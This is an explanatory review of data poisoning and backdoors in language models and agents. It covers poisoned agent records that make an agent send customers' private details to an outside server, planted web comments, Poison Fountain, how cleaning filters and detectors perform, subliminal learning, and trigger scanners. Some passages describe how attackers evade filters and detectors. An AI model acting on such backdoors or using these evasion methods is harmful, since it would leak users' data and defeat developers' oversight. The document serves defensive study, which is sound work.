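A small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a hidden behavior in a model. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 records of an agent handling customer requests for a simulated shop, plus poisoned records in which a trigger led the agent to send a customer's private details to an outside server. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned records, but it worked in 1% of tests with 80 and in 97% with 100. The poisoned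 agents did their normal work as well as clean ones. Four off-the-shelf safety models used to screen the data each flagged less than 8% of the directly poisoned records.

A developer who downloads a poisoned model can't rely on fine-tuning it with clean data to remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored models further on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in a simulated airline customer-service test and every time in a web-browsing test. But they had planted the backdoors by poisoning a quarter to a half of the training examples, so a backdoor planted with fewer poisoned examples might be easier to remove.

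Data collected in-house can also be tampered with. Many teams have a strong "teacher" agent browse websites or use tools, then train a smaller model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in what the teacher read, and some recordings showed it obeying them. Training on these recordings raised the rate at which the smaller model obeyed the same instructions from 41% to 92% in web tests and from 17% to 100% in shop tests. A record of origin for such data should therefore include every site and tool that the teacher used.

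Model checkpoints are difficult to inspect because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. An attacker may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in a capable agent. The program code that comes with a model can also be malicious. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes code that steals secrets from a developer's data during fine-tuning.

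Hubs have introduced safer file formats and automatic scanners, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that the scanners only look for code that runs when somebody loads the model. It argues that no scanner could detect a rule planted in the weights, because the rule looks like any other ability until the trigger appears. That seems too pessimistic, since Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could detect the edits it had made to neurons. A backdoor that an attacker trains into a model may be harder to find, because training changes many weights at once.

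Hugging Face also supports signed models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that few publishers use this and that no standard check works across different hubs. A developer can at least record the hash of the version they tested and refuse any other. This protects them if somebody later replaces the file, but not if the version they tested was already poisoned.

### What strict source rules cost

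Restricting a pretraining corpus to trusted sources makes it much smaller. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and Wikipedia supplies 0.067%, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Without Common Crawl, about 3% of the documents would remain, although some of these may be much longer than a typical web page. The remaining text would also be less varied, because reference works contain little casual conversation or practical advice from ordinary people. Careless filtering can also erase the experiences of marginalised groups, according to earlier research cited by Carlini and colleagues.

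The problem is worse in smaller languages, because their datasets often rely more heavily on Wikipedia and their Wikipedia editions are often easier to poison. Of 35 other language editions that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one to well-timed edits. The estimated success rate of such edits had a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Small editions are more vulnerable partly because they take less time to copy, which makes the moment of copying easier to predict. The open web is not an obvious alternative, because an attacker needs fewer pages to make up a large share of the text in a small language.

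It is unclear how much strict source rules would reduce a model's quality. For instance, Carlini and colleagues know how much data the hash check removes, but not how much worse it makes the model, because they did not train one on only the images that passed.

Developers can be much stricter in post-training. Boisvert and colleagues needed only about 4,000 records to fine-tune their shop agent, and a team could write or review that many itself. A pretraining corpus is far too large for that. Source checks can reduce the amount of poisoned text in it, but developers still have to screen the text.

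## What ordinary cleaning filters do to poisoned text

Ordinary cleaning steps discard most web text before any dedicated security check. Two 2026 studies measured how much poisoned text these steps also remove. The share ranged from a few per cent to nearly all, depending mostly on the text's format.

### How a pipeline cleans a page

Cleaning starts with text extraction. The tool used in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) ignores menus, headers, footers and advertisements. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version of each page, but Penedo and colleagues found that it left in too many menus. Their models did better when trained on text from a dedicated extractor, and *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports the same result for two such tools.

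Next, a small classifier estimates each page's language. English pipelines commonly keep a page if its score for English is at least 0.65. About 40% of Common Crawl's documents pass this test, according to *FineWeb2* (2025).

Rule-based quality checks count simple features of the text. For example, Penedo and colleagues drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, which removed about 10% of their tokens. They found this threshold by looking for features that differed between a better and a worse version of the same old crawl. C4, an older public corpus, uses a harsher rule that deletes every line without closing punctuation, which removes around 30% of the tokens. Another common rule, from the dataset behind DeepMind's early model Gopher, requires most words on a page to contain a letter. Such rules are very cheap to run. Ettinger and colleagues spent about $11,300 applying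 theirs to all of Olmo 3's raw web pages, and the length limits alone removed 40% of the pages.

The last step is often a learned quality classifier. Penedo and colleagues used a large language model to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores. Keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 reduced their corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Ettinger and colleagues trained their classifier to give higher scores to text that resembles chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on each topic.

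None of these steps checks whether a statement is true or whether a program works. The classifiers can also be poor at measuring quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, tested two widely used ones on pages that people had clearly labelled good or bad. They scored a good page above a bad one 52% and 65% of the time, where random scoring would do so 50% of the time. Reflection had chosen difficult pages, so the classifiers probably do better on ordinary ones.

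### The odds that a planted comment survives

An attacker doesn't need to own a website to get text into a corpus, because many sites let readers comment. Someone who wants future models to prefer one car maker could post short comments praising it under thousands of travel articles. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI estimate how many such comments would end up as training data. They call their method HALFLIFE, and it multiplies three probabilities:

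P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

A page is injectable if an attacker can place text on it. The text is captured if it remains after crawling and extraction. The last term is the chance that the page then passes the pipeline's filters.

To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues worked with saved pages. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl, replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the processing steps used for Olmo 3's corpus. They also posted comments on private copies of WordPress, the most common platform, to confirm that a crawler would collect them.

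| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based checks | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language checks | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%, of the pages with a captured comment. The chance of inclusion is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The nonsense backdoor described earlier was planted with 250 poisoned pages. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

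Nearly all of those attempts would end at a page with no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which automated tools could do easily. However, other figures in the study suggest that 190,000 attempts would be too few. In a larger sample, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account, so an attacker who did not want to register anywhere would have to try about 820,000 pages. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some comments, and the crawler would have to revisit the page after the comment appeared.

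Comments are also much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, while those documents averaged about 1,680. If the amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of pages, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, which would take more than six million attempts. Longer comments would reduce that number but would be easier to notice.

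The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of the same kind of page with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. At these rates, if 1% of comment pages were poisoned before filtering, about 0.8% would be poisoned afterwards.

A likely reason is that the filters judge each page as a whole, and a short comment hardly changes the totals. This would also explain why survival did not significantly improve when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed. They propose that extraction tools either delete comments or filter them separately from the article. Deleting them would prevent poisoning through comments but would also remove readers' useful answers and corrections.

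### Text that crawlers never store

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to poison training data, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to show text on other people's pages. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run them.

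Even crawlers that run scripts would not help the attacker much. When the team opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most ad slots filled, but usually with a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. About 6% of slots put text into the page itself. In the cases the team inspected, that text was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code, never an advertiser's words.

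Real propaganda sites have run into the same obstacle. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for several state-linked networks. Pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, mostly load their articles with scripts, so the archive contained pages without the article text. Common Crawl did capture articles from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network whose English-language site went from 37 archived articles in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later.

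A page in Common Crawl's archive may still not reach a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the opening sentences of archived articles to see if it would continue them. The model reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. It did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages before the model's training cutoff. DFRLab takes this as evidence that archived pages don't always become training data. That is true in general, but this test can't confirm it, because models don't reproduce most of the text they were trained on either.

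### Automatic rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some poison without anyone looking for it. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed every filter, then had a small OpenAI model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting almost eliminated poison that depended on odd-looking text. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to write nonsense, survived in 1.2% of documents. Word-for-word repetitions, meant to teach a model to reveal its instructions, survived in 1.0%. A third attack used a trigger meant to make the model answer harmful requests. The trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answers survived in 70%.

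False or biased claims survived rewriting much more often. The rewriting model preserved the claim that one company was better than another in 65.3% of documents, which is unsurprising because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The triggers in this test were meaningless strings of letters. A trigger made of ordinary words, like the most effective one in the agent experiments, might survive more often, but Graf and colleagues did not test one.

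### What the surviving comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how much more often this happened when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens than in a clean model of the same size.

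| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 150 million | +20.1 points | +5.6 points |
| 260 million | +19.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 709 million | +20.7 points | +0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

Every model had about the same bias after pretraining, but after fine-tuning the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. With a hundredth as much poison, 0.001% of tokens, the largest model still had a bias of 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 after fine-tuning.

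Those comments were formatted like a chatbot conversation, which a developer could filter out fairly easily. When the team removed the labels marking question and answer, the bias after pretraining was nearly as strong as with them, but after fine-tuning it was gone from the two largest models. So for this kind of poison, the attacker faces a trade-off between getting past filters and having a lasting effect.

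This is mildly reassuring about planted opinions, though even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards and the team used only one fine-tuning recipe. We can infer little from it about backdoors, since the agent backdoor described earlier became easier to trigger after fine-tuning.

### Poison Fountain

The comments in that study were experimental, but people also serve poisoned text to real crawlers. Poison Fountain, a web service launched around the start of 2026, generates faulty text and code. Website owners who object to AI training can redirect suspected crawlers to it. Futurism reported, citing one of The Register's sources, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

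Yage Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German security research centre, collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026 for *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Three people independently checked 322 of them for false facts, broken logic, and programming functions that did not exist or were used wrongly. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code responses and 69.6% of the text responses. The defects are easy to overlook. One program swaps the handling of two cases, and one sports report is about the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that does not exist.

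The CISPA team ran Poison Fountain's code through the public pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of programming models. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, the largest public code host. Of the checked files that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The poisoned code looked better than real code in some respects. For example, only 3.0% of its references to outside software failed to resolve, compared with 10.0% in a standard code corpus.

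StarCoder2's corpus comes from code repositories, but Poison Fountain sends its code to web crawlers. The test therefore shows only what would happen if somebody uploaded the code to a repository, which at least one other tool already does automatically.

For text, the outcome depended heavily on the pipeline. The CISPA team rebuilt the pipelines from C4, Penedo and colleagues' FineWeb, and *DataComp-LM*.

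| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text kept | Real technical documentation kept | Unfiltered crawl pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| C4 | 50.8% | 55.3% | 15.3% |

Poison Fountain looks better than the real web in the last column mostly because only 28% of the crawl pages were in English. Among crawl pages that passed the language check, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%. Technical documentation is a fairer comparison, because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it. The Gopher rule that most words must contain a letter accounted for 97.2% of the removals. Technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols, so it breaks this rule whether or not it is accurate. The DataComp-LM pipeline's near-perfect result is no better as evidence that it detects poisoned text, because the pipeline also rejected 98.8% of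 pages from the finished FineWeb corpus.

Learned classifiers rated the poisoned text more highly than real pages. The educational-value classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 it gave FineWeb's real pages. DataComp-LM's classifier, when used alone, rated 42.6% of the poisoned text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. A confident explanation of a programming tool reads like educational material even if the tool doesn't work that way.

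A language model could in principle check the content itself. The CISPA team gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human checkers agreed with each other at 0.92, and the best model agreed with them at 0.57. Three models estimated the overall defect rate correctly but flagged different documents than the human checkers did. All six models were small or old, so a current frontier model might do much better, but it would be expensive to run.

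Other researchers' poison survived filtering at least as well as Poison Fountain's. The CISPA team took three published sets of poisoned examples, covering film reviews, program code, and answers to harmful requests. Every example had a clean counterpart, and the team ran both versions through the pipelines. Their survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned version survived more often. In the set of harmful requests, for instance, the poison replaces a brief refusal with a long, fluent answer, which can help it pass filters that penalise short texts.

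The study covers only public pipelines, and large developers may have better private ones. The CISPA team did not train any models on Poison Fountain's output, so the study does not show how much damage that text would do. Wrong facts scattered over many topics may do less harm than the same number of documents that all teach a model one trigger.

### Crawler traps in real archives

A crawler trap, also called a tarpit, is instead meant to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth by offering it an endless maze of generated pages. When the CISPA team tested this on their own machines, a crawl of an ordinary site ended after 395 requests. A crawl of a trap called Iocaine still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the team stopped it after 1,500 requests.

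Most trap pages are poor training text, and the pipelines discard them. Iocaine's pages contain little except titles and links, and between 0% and 3.8% of them survived. Another trap, Nepenthes, strings words together according to how often they follow each other in real text, so its pages sound normal for a few words at a time but make no sense overall. Between 2.0% and 6.7% of them survived.

A blogger's trap was much more successful, with 69.1% of its archived pages passing FineWeb's filters. To find out why, the CISPA team copied its page layout, filled it with new nonsense, and changed one feature at a time. The copy passed 91.9% of the time, but only 16.4% without punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, although the text was equally meaningless in both versions.

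Some of this output has already reached public archives. Common Crawl's files for January to June 2026 contained 564 different documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Nepenthes accounted for 495 of them, the blogger's trap for 55 and Poison Fountain for 14. All three addresses belonged to the tools' own developers. These counts are small, but they are a minimum. The team excluded another 4,353 trap documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer because no Reddit post mentioned those sites. It also could not search for copies of Poison Fountain's text elsewhere, because the service generates new text for every request.

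One Nepenthes page also made it into FineWeb, a corpus that many people use to train models. The CISPA team found it by searching two of the crawls behind the corpus, which together contained 36 archived Nepenthes pages. The team's rebuilt pipeline kept 3.0% of such pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to remain. A single page is limited evidence, but it suggests that the laboratory survival rates are realistic.

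### Fewer poisoned documents, but a similar share

Treating these pipelines as poison detectors shows how little they discriminate. The false-positive rates below are for comparable clean documents.

| Text | Pipeline | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages with comments | Olmo 3's | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| Program code | StarCoder2's | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Technical documentation | FineWeb's | 98.4% | 99.7% |

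The numbers in the third and fourth columns are nearly equal, whereas a useful detector would have a much higher number in the third. In the last row, the pipeline removes slightly more of the real documentation than of the fake documentation.

Because 5.5% of poisoned comment pages pass the filters, an attacker has to plant about 18 times as many as without filters. Deleting pages at random, at the rate at which the filters remove clean ones, would have required 14 times as many. Only the difference between 14 and 18 could be due to the poison itself.

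Discarding 94.5% of the poison is valuable against simple backdoors, where the number of poisoned documents seems to matter most, even if the filter also discards most of the clean text. A filter that removes so much of both does very little against harms that depend on the poison's share of the corpus. The benefit also shrinks if developers replace the discarded pages with new ones, which can also contain poison.

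Developers who rely on this protection could also lose it without noticing when they adjust their filters for other reasons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, standard rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in Reflection's final collections of web pages on mathematics, code and science. That was about 1.8 trillion tokens the company wanted to keep. It now sorts pages by subject and applies different rules to each group. This is a sensible way to save good technical writing, but it may also let through more of Poison Fountain's text, which was mostly failing the filters because it looked like technical writing.

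## Detectors designed to find poison

Ordinary cleaning filters remove poisoned and clean text at similar rates because they weren't designed to tell the two apart. Researchers have built detectors that look for surprising wording, unusual patterns inside a model, a strong effect on training, or content that another model finds suspicious. Some work very well on the poison they were tested on. But the tests use small datasets, often with a far larger share of poison than the 250 documents in a billion discussed earlier. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of these detectors on pretraining text at scale.

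### Surprising words

Many early text backdoors used a rare word or an odd string of characters as the trigger. Such a trigger makes an ordinary sentence more surprising, so a defender can use a small language model to calculate each text's perplexity and discard the highest-scoring texts. This takes about as much computation as the small quality classifiers that developers already run on whole corpora. A method that needs less computation is to count words and flag any that are much more common in the suspect data than in trusted data.

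These checks work only if the poison is more unusual than the text around it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested a perplexity filter on three sets of poisoned training data. Each set planted a backdoor in a model trained on it, but also raised the model's score on a standard test, which would tempt developers to use the data. The triggers were ordinary features of the text, such as the formatting of the answer options or the topic of a tweet. The researchers set the filter to flag at most 5% of clean examples.

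| Poisoned data | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Harmless questions on sensitive topics | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

The filter did worse than random removal because the poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on the poisoned data and ranked the examples by how badly it predicted their answers. The poisoned answers were again easier to predict, almost without exception in two of the three sets. A likely reason is that many poisoned examples share one answer, which a model learns quickly.

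Wu and colleagues suggest that discarding the least surprising examples might work better. It would have on their data, but a defender would have to know in advance whether poisoned examples are more or less surprising than clean ones. In a web corpus, this rule would also remove standard legal notices and famous quotations, and an attacker could evade it by writing less predictable text.

Perplexity filtering may help only a little, even against a rare-word trigger. In the test of published poison sets described earlier, *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that a perplexity filter removed 3.4 percentage points more of the poisoned film reviews than of the clean ones. Published curation pipelines do not include this filter.

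### Outliers inside a model

As a model processes an example, each layer produces a list of numbers called a representation. Examples that the model treats alike usually have similar representations, so poisoned examples that share a trigger may form their own group, even when each looks normal to a reader.

Two methods from 2018 use this idea. Both start with a model already trained on the suspect data and examine one label at a time, such as all the images labelled "dog". Activation clustering sorts the representations into two groups and treats an unusually small or distinct group as suspect. Spectral signatures instead gives each example an outlier score:

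score(i) = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Here hᵢ is the representation of example i, h̄ is the average for that label, and v is the direction in which the representations vary most. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores.

This works if the poison is what makes the representations vary so much in direction v, which is unlikely when poison is very rare. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and their average representation is a distance d from the clean average. The gap between the two groups adds

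ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance along the line between them. To match a natural variance of σ², the distance d has to be about 4.6σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, it has to be 2,000σ.

These methods are also harder to apply to pretraining data, because web text has no labels to group it by and the defender would have to train a model on the poisoned corpus before screening it.

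*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses public models to produce the representations, so it doesn't need to train on the suspect data. Its filter screens collections of images with accompanying text for poison in four steps.

1. Convert every image and every text into a representation.
2. For each image, find the 10 most similar images and check whether their texts resemble its own.
3. Take five more measurements, including how often a phrase recurs and whether deleting it makes the text fit similar images better.
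4. Rank the examples on several combinations of these measurements and remove those that repeatedly come near the top. The filter sets the cut-off separately for each dataset.

The check in step 2 averages the similarity between an example's text and the texts of its k nearest images:

S(i) = (1/k) Σ tᵢ · tⱼ

Here tᵢ represents the example's own text and tⱼ represents a neighbour's text. A photograph of a dog with the caption "a red bus" would score low, because similar photographs have captions about dogs. Hundreds of such examples with the same phrase would look like an attack, though a single one could be an innocent mistake.

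The researchers compared TraceGuard with other filters on 19 poisoned datasets.

| Filter | What it checks | Mean recall | Mean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Whether the image and text match | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | Whether an AI model judges them consistent | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| TraceGuard | Patterns across many examples | 98.4% | 5.4% |

TraceGuard's recall was at least 90% on every set. After filtering, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases. But high recall did not always stop the attack. On one set, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, yet the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all of the poison would have cut the rate to about 1.6%.

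Rare poison was a problem here too. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of the data in one that mixed several sources, as a web corpus does.

An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can sometimes evade it. In one case, varying the wording of the poison cut recall to 12.7%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. In another, changing both images and text cut recall to 1%, but the attack's success rate with no filter in place also fell from 87.4% to 8.1%. Even a filter that an attacker can evade may therefore be worth running, because evading it can weaken the attack.

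The team timed TraceGuard on collections of up to about 600,000 examples. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples, which is encouraging for larger collections. However, five of its six measurements compare images with text, so developers can't apply it unchanged to a text-only corpus.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Influence methods start with something a trained model did and estimate which training examples contributed most to it. In the simplest version, the influence of a training example z on a behaviour b is

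influence(z, b) ≈ ∇L(z) · ∇L(b)

L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and the gradient ∇L shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would change L. If the product is large and positive, training on z also makes b more likely.

Calculating the gradient for every document in the training corpus takes about as much computing as pretraining the model. Each gradient also contains one number per weight, so for a 7-billion-parameter model it would fill about 14 gigabytes per document. Practical methods have to compress the gradients or examine only part of the corpus.

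*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several influence methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. The task was to find the examples responsible for a backdoor, given a prompt that had triggered it. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were very similar. A new method that uses the model's internal representations reached nearly 100% precision.

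The test began with a prompt that had already triggered the backdoor, which a developer screening a new corpus would not have. Influence methods are therefore more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one. For example, if users report that an assistant recommends a fake medicine, its developer could trace the advice to a few pages in the training data.

Even then, the developer should test whether removing those pages changes the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models poorly matched the actual effects of removing the examples or changing their weight in training.

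### A language model as judge

A defender can also ask a language model to read each document and decide whether somebody has tampered with it. This depends on the poison looking wrong to a careful reader. The model might flag a false claim or an answer that doesn't fit its question, but miss a trigger in a well-written page.

The computing cost is high but not prohibitive. An 8-billion-parameter judge would need roughly 110,000 hours on H100 chips to read ten trillion tokens, assuming the chips run at about 40% of their maximum speed. At $2 an hour, that is about $220,000. Using a frontier model as the judge would cost far more.

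The larger obstacle is accuracy. VDC, the judge in the TraceGuard comparison, found 98.4% of the poison in one dataset and none in another. At its average false-positive rate of 23%, it would remove 230 million clean documents from a corpus of a billion. VDC dates from 2024, so a judge built on a current model might do much better. Safety models missed most of the poisoned agent records in Boisvert and colleagues' study, but that result is weak evidence about judges for text because such models screen for generally harmful content rather than poison.

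A judge that reads one document at a time can also miss the combined effect of several documents. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor alone could plant one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. They conclude that checking examples in isolation can underestimate what a model will learn from a dataset. This is another reason not to rely on clean data to dilute poison.

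### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Poisoned data may sometimes contain nothing suspicious for a reader to find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
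2. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. The trait can also spread beyond that question. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that mention owls in answers to everyday questions.

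Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A small change that gives the teacher a preference for cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Training the student to write the same numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. A model with different starting weights can learn to match the numbers without acquiring the preference. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

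The effect is fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, training raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when the student received the same standing instructions as during training. With other instructions or none, the share was 13–20%. The effect also disappeared when the team trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a technique that needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

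*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports exceptions to both limits. A preference transferred when the researchers trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. It also transferred between models with different starting weights, although much more weakly. The table covers many runs with models of that size. A run counts as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students had all trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

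| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore seems to be much stronger with a shared starting point, but not to require one. The models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in a modern assistant is uncertain.

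Tang and colleagues also found that the data sometimes contains clues. They measured how often the biased teacher wrote each number, then generated random lists with the same frequencies. In the 160-million-parameter models, these random lists kept 40–92% of the effect. No single list revealed the preference, but a defender with clean output from the same model could have compared how often each number appeared. In a family of larger models, the random lists kept only 5–36% of the effect, so counting numbers would probably miss much of the signal.

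*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that poison without visible signs can also work across different model families, and that none of the 11 data-level defences tested reliably stopped it.

Developers now train on a lot of text written by other models, and even a careful reading of that text can't establish that it is safe. A developer should also record which model wrote it and under what instructions, and test that model for unwanted traits.

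### Scanning the trained model

Poison might get through every check on the data, so developers can also look for its effects in the finished model. Microsoft researchers built a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*).

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
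2. Search these outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. Test the ten most suspicious strings to see whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. It caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 20%.

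The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters whose backdoors came from fine-tuning. A backdoor from pretraining might be harder to find because the model is then trained on so much other text. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that their scanner mainly targets fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor that partial triggers don't activate.

Some backdoored models reproduce their poison less readily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This tested the idea behind the scanner's first step rather than the whole scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning or tone are harder to recover than fixed strings.

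A larger test gave similarly mixed results. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but not the trigger. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one by one and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

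That overstates what a defender could achieve, because the researchers had added the real trigger to the list. A real defender might never try the trigger, especially if it is several words long. Some models also misbehaved in response to almost anything. In one case, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe, so finding a string that worked did not show that the model had a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to mislead is suspicious anyway, and a developer would have good reason not to release it.

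Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared fine-tuned models with their originals and with clean fine-tuned versions. The method's top candidate for the trigger was part of the real one in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But it failed completely against an attacker who trained the model to evade this measurement, and the evasion did not weaken the backdoor. Khilar also quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a US government research programme, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

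If a scan recovers a trigger, the developer can search the corpus for that string, which is far easier than searching for unknown poison, then remove the matching documents and retrain. A clean scan is much less informative, because the model may have a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't find. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one layer of defence, alongside measures such as monitoring the model in use.

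### Limiting what an agent can do

Some defenses work even when the poison and the backdoor go undetected. The shop agent described earlier sent customers' private details to an outside server. If the software around such an agent allows connections only to approved addresses, the backdoor can still make the agent try to send the data, but the data won't reach the attacker that way. A coding agent that runs in an isolated environment, without passwords or access to the company's network, can do much less damage if a trigger makes it issue a harmful command.

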